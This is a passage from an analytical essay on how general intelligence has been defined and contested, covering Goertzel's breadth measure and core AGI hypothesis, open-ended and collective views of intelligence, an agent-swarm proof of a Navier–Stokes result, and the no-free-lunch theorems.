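*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) adapts Legg and Hutter's measure to people and practical AI systems, which combine some universality with much specialization. It replaces the fixed weights with weights that the researcher chooses: ν(μ) for how much environment μ counts, and γ(g, μ) for how much goal g counts in that environment. An agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" is its expected success at those goals in those environments, over periods that suit the goals. A second version, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", divides that success by the computing resources used, so it would rank the clever rat above the person.

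Goertzel then defined breadth separately. As he restates it in 2021, a context c is a combination of an environment, a goal and a period of time. Let χ(c) be the agent's expected reward in that context per unit of resources, and let τ(c) be 1 if the period makes sense for the goal and 0 if it does not. The share of the agent's weighted success that comes from context c is then

p(c) = ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ(c) χ(c) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all contexts)

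and the agent's intellectual breadth is the entropy of these shares:

breadth = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Entropy measures how evenly something is spread. It is zero if all the agent's success comes from one context and rises as the success spreads over more contexts. The table applies the formula to the three environments above, with one goal in each, equal costs, the same weights, and base-2 logarithms, which give an answer in bits.

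| Imaginary agent | Scores in the three environments | Weighted total | Breadth in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All-rounder | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4375 | 1.38 |
| Feeble all-rounder | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.04375 | 1.38 |
| Improved all-rounder | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6875 | 1.10 |

The all-rounder now scores clearly higher than the specialist on breadth, a difference that Legg and Hutter's sum could not show. Dividing by the total cancels out the overall level of ability, so the feeble all-rounder is exactly as broad as the competent one. This is what Goertzel means when he describes breadth as "largely orthogonal" to degree. Breadth alone therefore can't be general intelligence, since a machine could be very broad and nearly useless.

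The last row is harder to accept, because the improved all-rounder's breadth falls from 1.38 bits to 1.10 even though it has mastered one environment and lost nothing in the other two. The measure falls because its success is now less evenly spread. By the same reasoning, a generally competent person who becomes a brilliant cook has become narrower. Evenness is sensible to measure, but it isn't quite what people mean when they ask how many things a system can do. The result also depends on how the researcher divides the contexts, since splitting cooking into baking, frying and grilling would make the cook broader again.

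In his 2010 abstract, Goertzel promises "a rigorous distinction between 'general AI' and 'narrow AI'". His formula gives a number, but it sets no value at which narrow AI ends and general AI begins. It is rigorous about degrees of generality, relative to a chosen set of weights. Goertzel's 2014 hypothesis is about a difference in kind, which neither his formula nor Legg and Hutter's implies.

### The core AGI hypothesis, phrase by phrase

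Goertzel named the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014, although he and many others had discussed the idea for years. The hypothesis is that creating and studying synthetic intelligences with sufficiently broad scope and strong generalization is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying those with significantly narrower scope and weaker generalization. According to Goertzel, most researchers at the AGI conferences worked under some version of it.

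"Sufficiently broad" needs a standard, but Goertzel gives only a parenthetical example, human-level or greater. If the phrase just meant broad enough for the difference to appear, the hypothesis would be circular, and no observation could count against it. Taking the human level as the standard avoids this but leaves a large gap. A system with half the scope of a person might be neither sufficiently broad nor "significantly narrower", in which case the hypothesis would not apply to it.

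The hypothesis also requires both broad scope and strong generalization. This requirement excludes a collection of a thousand separate programs, however many tasks they cover, because none of them can generalize to a new task. It may also exclude a newly built machine that could learn anything but has not learned much yet. Voss would have disagreed about that machine, because Voss defined general intelligence as the skills needed to acquire other skills. Under that definition, a system could have general intelligence before it could do anything in particular.

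"Qualitatively different" means that the larger thing needs parts, principles or skills that the smaller one does not have. A warehouse with a million books is very different from one with a thousand, but not qualitatively, because someone who knows how to run the small one mostly needs more shelves and staff to run the large one. The words "at bottom" allow for a good deal of surface similarity. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI, accept that AGI projects share many problems and techniques with conventional ones.

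Taken literally, Goertzel's sentence compares "the creation and study of" broad and narrow systems, not the systems themselves. The work could differ because the systems do, but there could be other explanations. Researchers may need different habits, tests or funding to build broad systems even if those systems differ from narrow ones only in degree.

### Two readings

On a weak reading, the hypothesis is a claim about research, namely that researchers have to design, train and test general systems differently from narrow ones. Wang and Goertzel took this view in 2012, writing that AGI projects "are conceived, carried out, and evaluated differently". Conventional projects solve problems in one domain, sometimes in the hope that someone will connect the solutions later. An AGI project often starts with a blueprint of the whole system.

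On a strong reading, the hypothesis is about the systems, and it means that there is a real discontinuity between narrow and general ones. Either a general system has something that no narrow system has to any degree, or a small change in design produces a very large change in generality. When Goertzel returned to the hypothesis in 2023, he presented it as a position on whether the boundary between narrow AI and AGI is continuous, which is much closer to this reading than his 2014 wording.

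The weak reading can be true without the strong one. Running a city differs in kind from running a hamlet, since a city needs sewers, courts and a budget office, but no single house turned the hamlet into a city. The reverse is also possible. Water changes abruptly when it freezes, but making ice only takes more of the same cooling. If general intelligence were like ice, a sharp boundary would separate narrow systems from general ones, but ordinary research could still cross it without changing its methods. An argument for one reading therefore does not automatically support the other, though people on both sides have often treated them as a single claim.

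### Arguments for a difference in kind

One argument is that improving a narrow program's performance at its task does not make it better at adapting, because people still have to rework it when its context changes. Engineers could have made Deep Blue faster and better at chess every year, but it would have come no closer to coping with a change in the rules without their help.

This supports the weak reading well. If improving performance on a task does not improve adaptability, then someone who wants adaptability has to work on it and measure it directly. It supports the strong reading less well, because adaptability comes in small amounts, as a series of simple agents described by Legg and Hutter shows. The basic learner with its table cannot discover that it should alternate between two actions, because it ignores its own previous action. An agent that remembers two steps can. Neither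 will give up a small reward now for a larger one on the next turn, but an agent that looks two steps ahead will. Each agent copes with more environments than the last without human help, and there is no obvious break in the series. All of these agents are very primitive, though, so a break might still come later.

Goertzel also argues that general intelligence depends on parts working together, which he calls cognitive synergy. He thinks that a system with realistic computing resources and the sorts of goals people have needs several kinds of memory: for facts, procedures, particular events, sensations, goals, and what deserves attention. Each kind has its own learning process, which sometimes gets stuck. In a system with cognitive synergy, a process can detect that it is stuck and use the others to continue. For example, a person who can't remember the rule for opening a stiff jar may recall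 seeing somebody run one under hot water, and try that.

If this is right, researchers who study the parts in isolation will miss much of what matters. Pennachin and Goertzel had already argued that solving narrow subproblems separately contributes less to real AI than researchers commonly believe. Wang and Goertzel report that most AGI researchers think bundling special-purpose systems together cannot produce a general one. Ronald Brachman raised a similar concern outside the AGI community. Wang quotes him as saying, in a presidential address to the main American AI association, that researchers must consider the "integration and synergies of components in an overall system".

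Synergy would also make progress hard to see. As a rough illustration, suppose a task requires six parts to work and each fails independently. If each part works half the time, the whole system succeeds in fewer than 2 percent of attempts. At 90 percent reliability per part it succeeds about 53 percent of the time, and at 99 percent about 94 percent. Researchers could improve every part steadily for years while the whole system still almost always failed, and then it would seem to become capable suddenly. Goertzel argued in 2014 that human-level AGI might be fairly easy to recognize, for example by whether a robot could graduate from a university, but that measures of partial progress were still controversial and problematic.

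However, the jump in the illustration comes entirely from gradual improvements, so a sudden change in what a system can do is not proof of a discontinuity in how it works. Also, if synergy implies that a half-finished AGI will perform badly, then poor results should be expected from promising and hopeless designs alike. The argument is a reason to be patient with AGI projects, but it does not help distinguish the promising ones from the hopeless ones.

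The most direct argument for the strong reading comes from biology. The Alignment Forum's entry *general intelligence* supposes, for the sake of argument, that human brains have a set of factors, absent in chimpanzee brains, that together let people learn a huge variety of domains without having instincts for them. People worked out relativity and built skyscrapers with brains that evolved for neither. The contrast with chimpanzees is striking, but it compares two surviving species, and the intermediate ones are extinct. Much of the difference between a modern engineer and a chimpanzee is also knowledge that other people accumulated over thousands of years. A small difference in the ability to learn from others might have been enough to start that accumulation.

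Wang draws a different kind of boundary. He thinks computer science assumes sufficient knowledge and resources while AI assumes insufficient ones, so AI is not a branch of computer science. He blames many of AI's past failures on staying too close to the assumptions of computer science. This is a difference in kind with practical consequences for design, but it does not match the boundary in Goertzel's hypothesis. A program that did only one job, but learned it with little time and information, would count as intelligent by Wang's criterion and narrow by Goertzel's.

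### Tricks and degrees

The main rival view is that human intelligence is a collection of narrow tricks, a possibility that Deep Blue's victory left open. Legg and Hutter offer some support for it when they note that much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from human sense organs. They also question whether people would score very high on their measure compared with some machine learning algorithms. The psychologist Howard Gardner divided intelligence into nine types, including musical, spatial and interpersonal. In his presidential address to the American AI association, Randall Davis proposed treating "intelligence as a collective noun" and AI as the study of the many possible designs for it. Davis admired the diversity of the field, though Brachman later worried about its fragmentation.

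If the collection view is correct, it undermines both readings of the core AGI hypothesis, because researchers could build a general system by adding one narrow program after another. AGI researchers reply that people constantly do things they didn't evolve to do, such as playing checkers, driving and doing algebra, and so can't have had a ready-made skill for them. They argue that a list of existing skills doesn't explain what produces the new ones.

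A defender of the collection view can answer that learning is itself several tricks, such as imitation, trial and error, and reasoning by analogy. The disagreement is then about whether the ability to acquire skills is another skill or different in kind. The collection view seems more plausible for the skills themselves than for the ability to acquire them. But learning can consist of several mechanisms and still be different from the skills it produces, and AGI researchers who believe in cognitive synergy accept both claims.

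The other challenge is that generality comes in degrees. Goertzel agrees that it does, and Wang also treats intelligence as a matter of degree. The hypothesis could still be true, since a continuous scale can contain a sharp change, as when water freezes. But anyone who believes in such a discontinuity has to say where on the scale it is, or at least what would cause it. Cognitive synergy was the AGI community's best candidate for a cause, but nobody had shown where its effects should begin. The weak reading of the hypothesis is less exposed to this challenge, because a large difference in degree can require different methods even without a sharp boundary.

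### What evidence would count

Success at one impressive task is weak evidence of general intelligence. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, discusses the "coffee test", which Goertzel and colleagues had proposed the year before. A robot has to enter an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the machine, the coffee and the right buttons. The idea came from a remark by Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build such a robot. Making coffee is a better test than playing chess because kitchens vary so much. But once the test is famous, a company can train a robot on thousands of kitchens just to pass it, and that robot might be unable to do other chores, such as laundry.

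The weak reading predicts which research will succeed. It would gain support if engineers repeatedly found that methods which raise scores on particular tasks leave adaptability unchanged, and if the most adaptable systems came from projects that had aimed at adaptability throughout. It would lose support if narrow research led to a general system without any change of method, for example if engineers connected programs built separately for vision, language and planning, and the result could handle tasks the engineers had not planned for. Most AGI researchers of the period expected this to fail, so their version of the hypothesis could be refuted.

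The strong reading is a claim about how systems are distributed, so testing it would take many systems of different designs. A researcher could give them all the same unfamiliar tasks and record how much practice and human help each one needs. Two distinct clusters of results would be evidence of a discontinuity, as would a small design change that moved a system from the lower cluster to the upper. A smooth spread would be evidence against it. The researcher could also disable one part of a capable system at a time. If there is strong synergy, losing any one part should damage performance on almost every task, whereas on the collection view it should remove only a few skills. Both tests would need graded scores, because a pass mark can make gradual progress look like a leap, as with the six parts above.

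In 2014 nobody had the systems to run such tests. Wang and Goertzel had complained in 2012 that decades of results in narrow domains had led to no clear progress toward AI's original goal. The complaint was fair, but AGI research had not reached that goal either. Goertzel had been building prototypes since 1997, first Webmind, then the Novamente Cognition Engine and then OpenCog. By his own account, people used each in practical narrow applications, while the AGI experiments on them improved understanding more than they produced impressive results.

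## 2015 to 2026: the objection that AGI presupposes a single, bounded agent

The definitions of general intelligence from 2007 to 2014 take for granted that there is one thing to measure. From 2015 on, several critics objected that this starting point is already too narrow, because it assumes a well-defined individual, much like a person, that has goals and uses its abilities to reach them. Critics often attack this picture as a single assumption, but it contains three:

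- **A boundary.** Something separates the agent from its environment, so that an observer can tell what the agent did from what merely happened around it.
- **Given goals.** The standard of success exists before the agent starts work.
- **A unified self.** One thing has all the abilities and decides when to use each of them.

One of these assumptions can be true without the others. A thermostat has a boundary and a goal, but nobody thinks it has a self. A hospital can set broken legs, run a payroll and train nurses, although probably nobody who works there can do all of that. A newborn baby has an obvious boundary but hardly any of the goals it will have at thirty. So an argument against one of these assumptions may not refute the others.

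### Open-ended intelligence

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, made the most thorough attack on the assumptions of boundaries and given goals. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, they start from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and list what it assumes. The agent has a clear boundary, which also determines how it can interact with the outside world. The environment exists in advance, independently of any observer, and the agent can learn its rules but can't change them. The agent has goals, since environments don't really give rewards and some states are better than others only relative to what the agent wants. The agent also starts with knowledge from past interactions and the ability to work out which action suits which observation.

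Weinbaum and Veitas find all of this reasonable for practical purposes, but they object that a supposedly general concept of intelligence leaves out the process of evolution or development that produced the agent, its boundary and its goals. They think this process may itself be a kind of intelligence.

Weinbaum and Veitas argue that it would be absurd to repair the definition by giving the agent a universal goal that includes every particular one, because any actions that served one part of that goal would damage another. For example, suppose that for every goal that pays a reward of r for some outcome, there is an opposite goal that pays 1 − r, and that all goals count equally. Every outcome then earns an average reward of one half, so an agent that did nothing would do as well as any other. An agent needs to prefer some outcomes to others before it can act intelligently.

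This is a good argument against an agent that has every goal at once, but Legg and Hutter proposed one that faces a single environment at a time and learns from the rewards which goal applies. Similarly, a strong chess player can try to win or to lose on request, but not both at once. Somebody else still has to make the request, and that part of the objection remains. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that general intelligence starts well before problem-solving, when the problems themselves take shape.

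They also claim that the standard definition excludes environments that contain other intelligent agents, whose goals may form only as they interact. That seems too strong. Legg and Hutter's measure covers every environment that a program could describe. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, points out that these environments can involve cooperative tasks and other intelligent beings. The measure therefore allows for a partner whose goals change, but not for a change in the goals of the agent being tested, because the rewards fix those from outside.

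Weinbaum and Veitas's alternative is open-ended intelligence, the process by which agents, goals and boundaries form. They base it on the work of the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who used the word "individuation" for the process by which something becomes a distinct individual. Simondon thought of an individual as a temporary, fairly stable stage in a continuing process, whereas most people think of individuals as basic and ask how one turns into another.

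Their example is two people arguing about something they have to do together. The situation is unstable while the argument lasts, because one of them may suddenly understand the other and change her mind, or they may discover that they disagree even more than they thought. Each point they settle becomes a position that both will support in future, so the pair gradually acquires an identity of its own, with views that an outsider could describe. Nobody could have deduced these views beforehand from what each person believed. The points they have not settled may later extend the agreement or destroy it.

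Boundaries can form in a similar way without anyone drawing them. In any network of interacting things, some will happen to affect each other more than they affect the rest. If interaction makes further interaction likelier, these chance clusters become more distinct. Guests at a party, for example, drift into conversations and within an hour have formed groups with their own jokes. Some clusters then develop processes that keep each other going, as the organs of a body do, and people normally recognize these clusters as individuals. Weinbaum and Veitas add that most individuals have a "fluid identity". They keep most of their properties from one moment to the next but may become radically different over long periods.

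An infant is perhaps the easiest case to accept. Weinbaum and Veitas argued in *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014) that people become highly competent only after a long development, during which the line between self and world also forms. They concluded that anyone who wants to understand general intelligence should study this development rather than the finished skills. By 2015 their main example was natural selection, which produced excellent solutions to problems nobody had posed. They think evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else does.

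The idea becomes less useful as it gets broader. Weinbaum and Veitas accept that rivers, weather systems and wars also show a limited form of intelligence, since these are individuals too, and they say that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly". It is hard to see how an engineer could use it to compare two machines. But they offer it only as a complement to the standard definition, and it suggests a different place to look for the discontinuity in the core AGI hypothesis. They call open-ended intelligence "qualitatively different" from the usual kind, the same phrase Goertzel uses for the difference between broad and narrow AI. However, they draw the line between solving given problems and forming new ones, so a machine that could do any task it was given but never came up with one would be on the same side as Deep Blue.

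### How far Goertzel agreed

Goertzel accepted much of this. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017), Goertzel and Monroe suggested thinking of humans as one sort of "self-organizing, complex adaptive system", a system of many parts that arranges itself and adjusts to its surroundings without a central plan. They credited Weinbaum and Veitas with the related view that the crux of intelligence is changing oneself to understand the world in new ways and find new goals. They also expected hybrids of living tissue and machinery to make the word "artificial" vaguer, which is a problem about boundaries. And they suspected that much of real intelligence lies in finding the right language for modeling a situation, after which getting the best score is mostly calculation.

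The new name did not replace "AGI", even in Goertzel's own work. In a 2023 talk, which Goertzel and colleagues quote in their paper on the Hyperon system, he said that Weinbaum's view had made him reconsider his "previous fixation" on complex goals in complex environments. The view matched his experience of setting goals and then redefining or abandoning them, though he called it partly impressionistic and not fully rigorous. He kept both conceptions, describing Hyperon as a system meant to achieve complex goals and to be an open-ended intelligence.

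Goertzel gave up the idea that goals must stay fixed, but he conceded less about boundaries. In his summary, an intelligent system tries to keep existing as a bounded system while also trying to become something more. This is less radical than the 2015 paper, which describes a process that begins before there is any system to preserve and has no built-in tendency to preserve one.

### General capability from many services

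The engineer K. Eric Drexler attacked the third assumption, the unified self. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that a large set of specialized AI services could do everything people expected from AGI, with no single general agent among them. He called this model comprehensive AI services. A service is anything that performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a document or recognizing a face.

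Drexler starts from the premise that organizations already have superhuman abilities. A chemical company can do things that no individual could, because some of its staff know organic chemistry and others know finance or mechanical engineering. These subjects depend little on one another, so different people can learn them at the same time, and combining everyone's daily work in one mind would bring little benefit. He thinks the same reasoning applies to machines. He cites a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component passed sentence fragments to a few small networks chosen from thousands. Translation looks like a single task, but the small networks, which all started with the same design, came to specialize in different aspects of language during training.

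He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet. A request goes to the nearest suitable service. If someone asks for a program to classify rocks in photographs from Mars and no such service exists, the request goes to a slower, more resource-intensive service that develops new ones. It gathers data, trains a classifier and adds it to the available services, so the next request of this kind gets a quick answer.

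AGI researchers had mostly denied that a bundle of narrow programs could become general, but Drexler's collection is more than such a bundle because its development service lets it extend itself. He concludes that it would already be a general intelligence, and that the usual picture of AGI differs mainly in its assumption of "unitary agency".

Drexler may have moved the general intelligence to another part of the system instead of eliminating it. A service that can develop a competent program for almost any request has to handle tasks its makers never anticipated, which is close to the definition of AGI. Drexler answers that this service would itself coordinate narrower ones, such as services for choosing an algorithm or for testing. That could be right, but he had no working example near the necessary scale. In 2019 he also doubted that one system could generalize across the whole range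 of human knowledge, shortly before single language models began to translate, write code and answer questions about chemistry.

Even if general-purpose models are the better way to build AI, Drexler's main point still holds, because it requires only that broad ability can exist without belonging to a single agent. His argument does not support Weinbaum and Veitas on goals, however, because his services have definite tasks that people give them.

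### Individualism in the definitions

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, divide the assumption of a single agent differently, into two kinds of individualism, as part of a wider argument that definitions of AGI involve choices about values. Ontological individualism treats intelligence as a property of an individual person or model. Methodological individualism means measuring it by testing each system by itself instead of among others.

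The distinction is useful because a researcher can accept one idea without the other. A test that has one model negotiate with five strangers, and scores only that model, treats intelligence as belonging to an individual but measures it socially. A written exam that a team of models takes together treats intelligence as belonging to a group but does not measure it socially.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find both kinds of individualism in much AI research. Benchmarks mostly score individual models on tasks they do alone, and Chollet's and Morris's proposals rely mostly or entirely on tests of individual agents. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions. Their main one is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts firms, academic communities and whole countries as ways of increasing intelligence, and who compares machines with the combined intellectual ability of humanity as well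 as with one person. Since Bostrom is a leading theorist of superintelligence and rejects ontological individualism, it can't be essential to the subject.

They argue that the choice has practical effects, because a laboratory that wants to rival an isolated person may build something quite different from one that wants to reproduce what a society can do. They do not say which would be better. They also suggest that AI systems often cause unexpected harm because their developers tested them on tasks without any social setting. That is plausible, but it is a stronger argument for better testing of individual systems than for the view that intelligence belongs to groups.

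Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to taking goals as given. Most definitions treat intelligence as skill at reaching whatever goals an agent has. An alternative would include the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing, and perhaps to refuse it. Weinbaum and Veitas ask a different question, where goals come from, since an agent could be very good at inventing goals but very bad at judging them.

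### AGI as a property of many systems

By 2025 AI agents could use tools and send each other messages, and the idea of a collective AGI became more concrete. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind paper, set out the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis that general capability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. In its example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first asks the second to search for news and company filings, the third to extract the figures, and the fourth to run the analysis in code, and then it writes the summary.

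Tomašev and colleagues expect this largely for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists, along with software that sends each task to the right one. AGI would then be "a state of affairs" in an economy of agents. It might also arrive without anyone noticing, since nobody could run a standard test on it. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general.

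The requirement of different subjects matters because many collectives are narrow. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) points to ant colonies and schools of fish, in which simple individuals following local rules can together solve problems that look sophisticated. An ant colony shows intelligence without a central self, but its abilities don't extend to unrelated subjects.

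Others have made stronger claims for collectives. *Holos* (2026), which describes a very large system of language-model agents, suggests that AGI may be a large-scale property of an ecosystem of agents rather than a single artifact. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that coordinated agents are a foreseeable route to AGI and that making a single model ever larger is not the only route. They concede that no one has proved theoretically that such systems are better overall.

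Existing collectives may also not fit the patchwork hypothesis, which depends on agents with complementary skills. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialization among today's agents is often superficial, since many are copies of one general model with different instructions, and that the gains often come from doing many things in parallel. They say it is an open question whether a group of near-identical agents can be more than a faster version of one of them.

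### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

The most striking case so far is from September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

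News reports disagreed about who had solved the Millennium Prize problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) credited an internal model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credited 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* credited the company.

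OpenAI's account shows why it is hard to choose. On September 1, after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the prize problems, its staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The agents ran on a new model still in training. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Staff asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

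After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems, and gave them the new result. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the start. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form a computer could check.

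The model itself may explain the result, since every agent ran on it and OpenAI gives its sudden improvement as one of the reasons for making the attempt. The agents also seem to have done much of their thinking separately. They sent 2.7 million messages while producing about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write, or about 48,000 tokens per message. But OpenAI describes no attempt by a single agent, so nobody outside the company can tell whether one would have succeeded with more time. The model also changed during the attempt.

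The winning team has the best claim to the proof because it produced it. The team's boundary is less clear, since it had received ideas from other groups and not all of its members had started on this problem. This is quite close to what Weinbaum and Veitas mean by a fluid identity. But the team is a weak candidate for a general intelligence, because people had assembled it for one problem.

OpenAI's whole system is broad, but only because it includes people. A company of mathematicians could handle unfamiliar tasks long before it had any AI. Tomašev and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, and would still count a network that hired humans for narrow jobs as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the AI agents set the objectives and did the coordinating. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and decided where to put the effort, so the whole system does not qualify.

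Even the company as a whole has no clear boundary. The rumors concerned the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on a related problem. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see their work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

The most defensible answer is that the team found the proof, with help from the staff, but that if anything here is a general intelligence, it is the model together with the software that runs it as agents. OpenAI could apply the same combination to other problems, as it did that week. One proof, however hard, shows a very high level of performance but little about scope. The proof also cannot simply be credited to OpenAI's public model. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that GPT-6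 Astra cannot necessarily do what several systems do together.

### The replies

Defenders of AGI can answer the objection about boundaries by choosing a boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent always depends on a reference frame, a set of prior commitments that includes where to draw the line around it. Teachers draw such a line when they decide whether students may use calculators in an exam. Results with and without calculators differ, but both are informative if everyone knows which rule applied. Genewein and colleagues, who are unusually explicit about their boundary, note that if people may use any tool, humans count as superintelligent at every task, because they could first build a superintelligence and have it do the work. To rule this out, they compare machines with tens of thousands of human experts who work for ten years with the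 technology of 2010.

The same reply works for goals only up to a point. A tester can specify a goal and see how well a system reaches it, which is all that Legg and Hutter's measure needs. But Weinbaum and Veitas never denied that such tests are possible. They claim that the tests miss the part of intelligence that produces goals. A defender could accept this and treat the ability to find worthwhile problems as one more ability to test, but someone would then have to decide which problems are worthwhile.

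A collective can also count as one system, which answers the charge of ontological individualism. Genewein and colleagues say that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. Legg and Hutter's mathematics doesn't require an individual, because a committee can follow a rule for choosing actions as well as a single mind can. But the committee must produce one action at a time. The Navier–Stokes team could do that, because it delivered a single proof. The reply works less well for the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe, because a loose economy of agents that buy and sell services has no joint output to score.

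Most definitions of AGI don't require a self. Pennachin and Goertzel's early definition did, because it included thoughts, worries and feelings, and the objection is fair there. Scope and generalization are about what a system can do, and Drexler's services, if they worked, would have both without any single service having all the abilities. The core AGI hypothesis also allows abilities to be spread across separate services. Cognitive synergy, Goertzel's main reason for expecting a difference in kind between narrow AI and AGI, requires that the parts help each other when they get stuck, and separate agents that exchange messages could do that as well as the parts of one mind.

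## 2019 to 2026: the objection that no intelligence is general

Some critics deny that any intelligence can be general. They argue that every mind and machine, including the human mind, is good at some problems at the expense of others. The most prominent of these critics is Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner who worked at Meta for 12 years. The mathematics behind the argument goes back to the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s.

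### The no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose a program has read seven bits, all of them 1, and has to predict the eighth. Two possible worlds fit what it has read, one in which the next bit is 0 and one in which it is 1. If the two are equally likely, a program that predicts 1 will be right half the time, and so will a program that predicts 0. A program that hedges, predicting 1 with probability q, is right with probability

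½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

for any value of q. The first seven bits are no help, because both worlds contain them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a slightly longer example, in which a person predicts each morning whether the day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. A method must specify a prediction for each of seven possible records of earlier days, so there are 128 possible methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one, so averaged over the eight histories it is wrong half the time. This holds both for always predicting "tasty" and for predicting the opposite of whatever happened yesterday.

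David Wolpert published early versions of the theorems in 1992. In the version for learning, if all possible problems are equally likely, every learning algorithm does only as well as random guessing on cases it did not meet in training. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains why: for every situation in which an algorithm does well on new cases, there is an inverse situation in which it does badly. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result in 1997 for search, where a program looks for the best option by trying some of the possibilities.

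*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes a consequence of the theorems that most scientists would find absurd. Two scientists test the same learning algorithms on data they have held back. One then uses the algorithm that did best, and the other uses the one that did worst. On average over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well.

Taken literally, this argument proves more than critics of AGI need. If all learners performed equally well, a person would do no better than a coin toss, and nobody could say that people can learn a wider range of things than Deep Blue can.

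### Why real problems are different

The theorems treat every possible problem as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who pointed out that this amounts to assuming a random universe in which learning is impossible. No algorithm can learn better than any other in such a universe, where the chance of another sunrise would still be fifty-fifty after a million of them.

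Wolpert treats the even distribution of problems as a mathematical tool, not a claim about the real world. He concludes that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is given. Knowing that real problems are unevenly distributed doesn't show which algorithm fits them. He also compares algorithms across all possible distributions of problems, and finds that any advantage one has over another under some distributions is matched by a disadvantage under the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only repeats the original assumption, applied to distributions instead of problems, and that Wolpert gives no reason to accept it in either case.

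They keep a weaker statement that needs no averaging. Any fixed procedure for drawing conclusions from data does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. This rules out a learner that succeeds wherever any learner could, but one learner can still be far better than another at the problems that actually come up.

How broad a real learner can be then depends on how much those problems have in common. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue they have a lot in common. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, which also appears in Legg and Hutter's definition. At most one string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself, but real data sets usually compress well, and so do the labels people attach to them.

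Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favor simple patterns, even in fields they were not designed for. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, as images and gave them to networks built for photographs. Although the tables have no spatial layout, the networks learned enough from them for the researchers to prove guarantees about their accuracy on new cases. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probabilities to simpler number sequences, and so did networks with random settings before any training. The researchers also showed that a program can choose its own learning method by testing many candidates on held-back data, with little loss of accuracy. Engineers used to make this choice by hand for each problem, which is part of the rework that makes a system narrow.

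This is good evidence that one learner can serve many fields, and it gives some support to Legg and Hutter's decision to weight simple environments more heavily. It is weaker evidence that a single learner will do well in each field, since a network built for photographs can predict airline delays better than chance and still do worse than a method designed for tables. Wolpert had objected to earlier arguments of this type that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about the world. That is true, but Goldblum and colleagues checked the assumption against real data, which nobody can do for a universe where all problems are equally likely. A harder difficulty is that people chose which data to collect, so no collection of human data sets will contain any classes of problems that people never notice.

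### LeCun's case that people are specialists

LeCun argues that there are tasks people are unable to do, and that human intelligence looks general only because people can't imagine those tasks. He made the argument in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, released on August 31, 2019.

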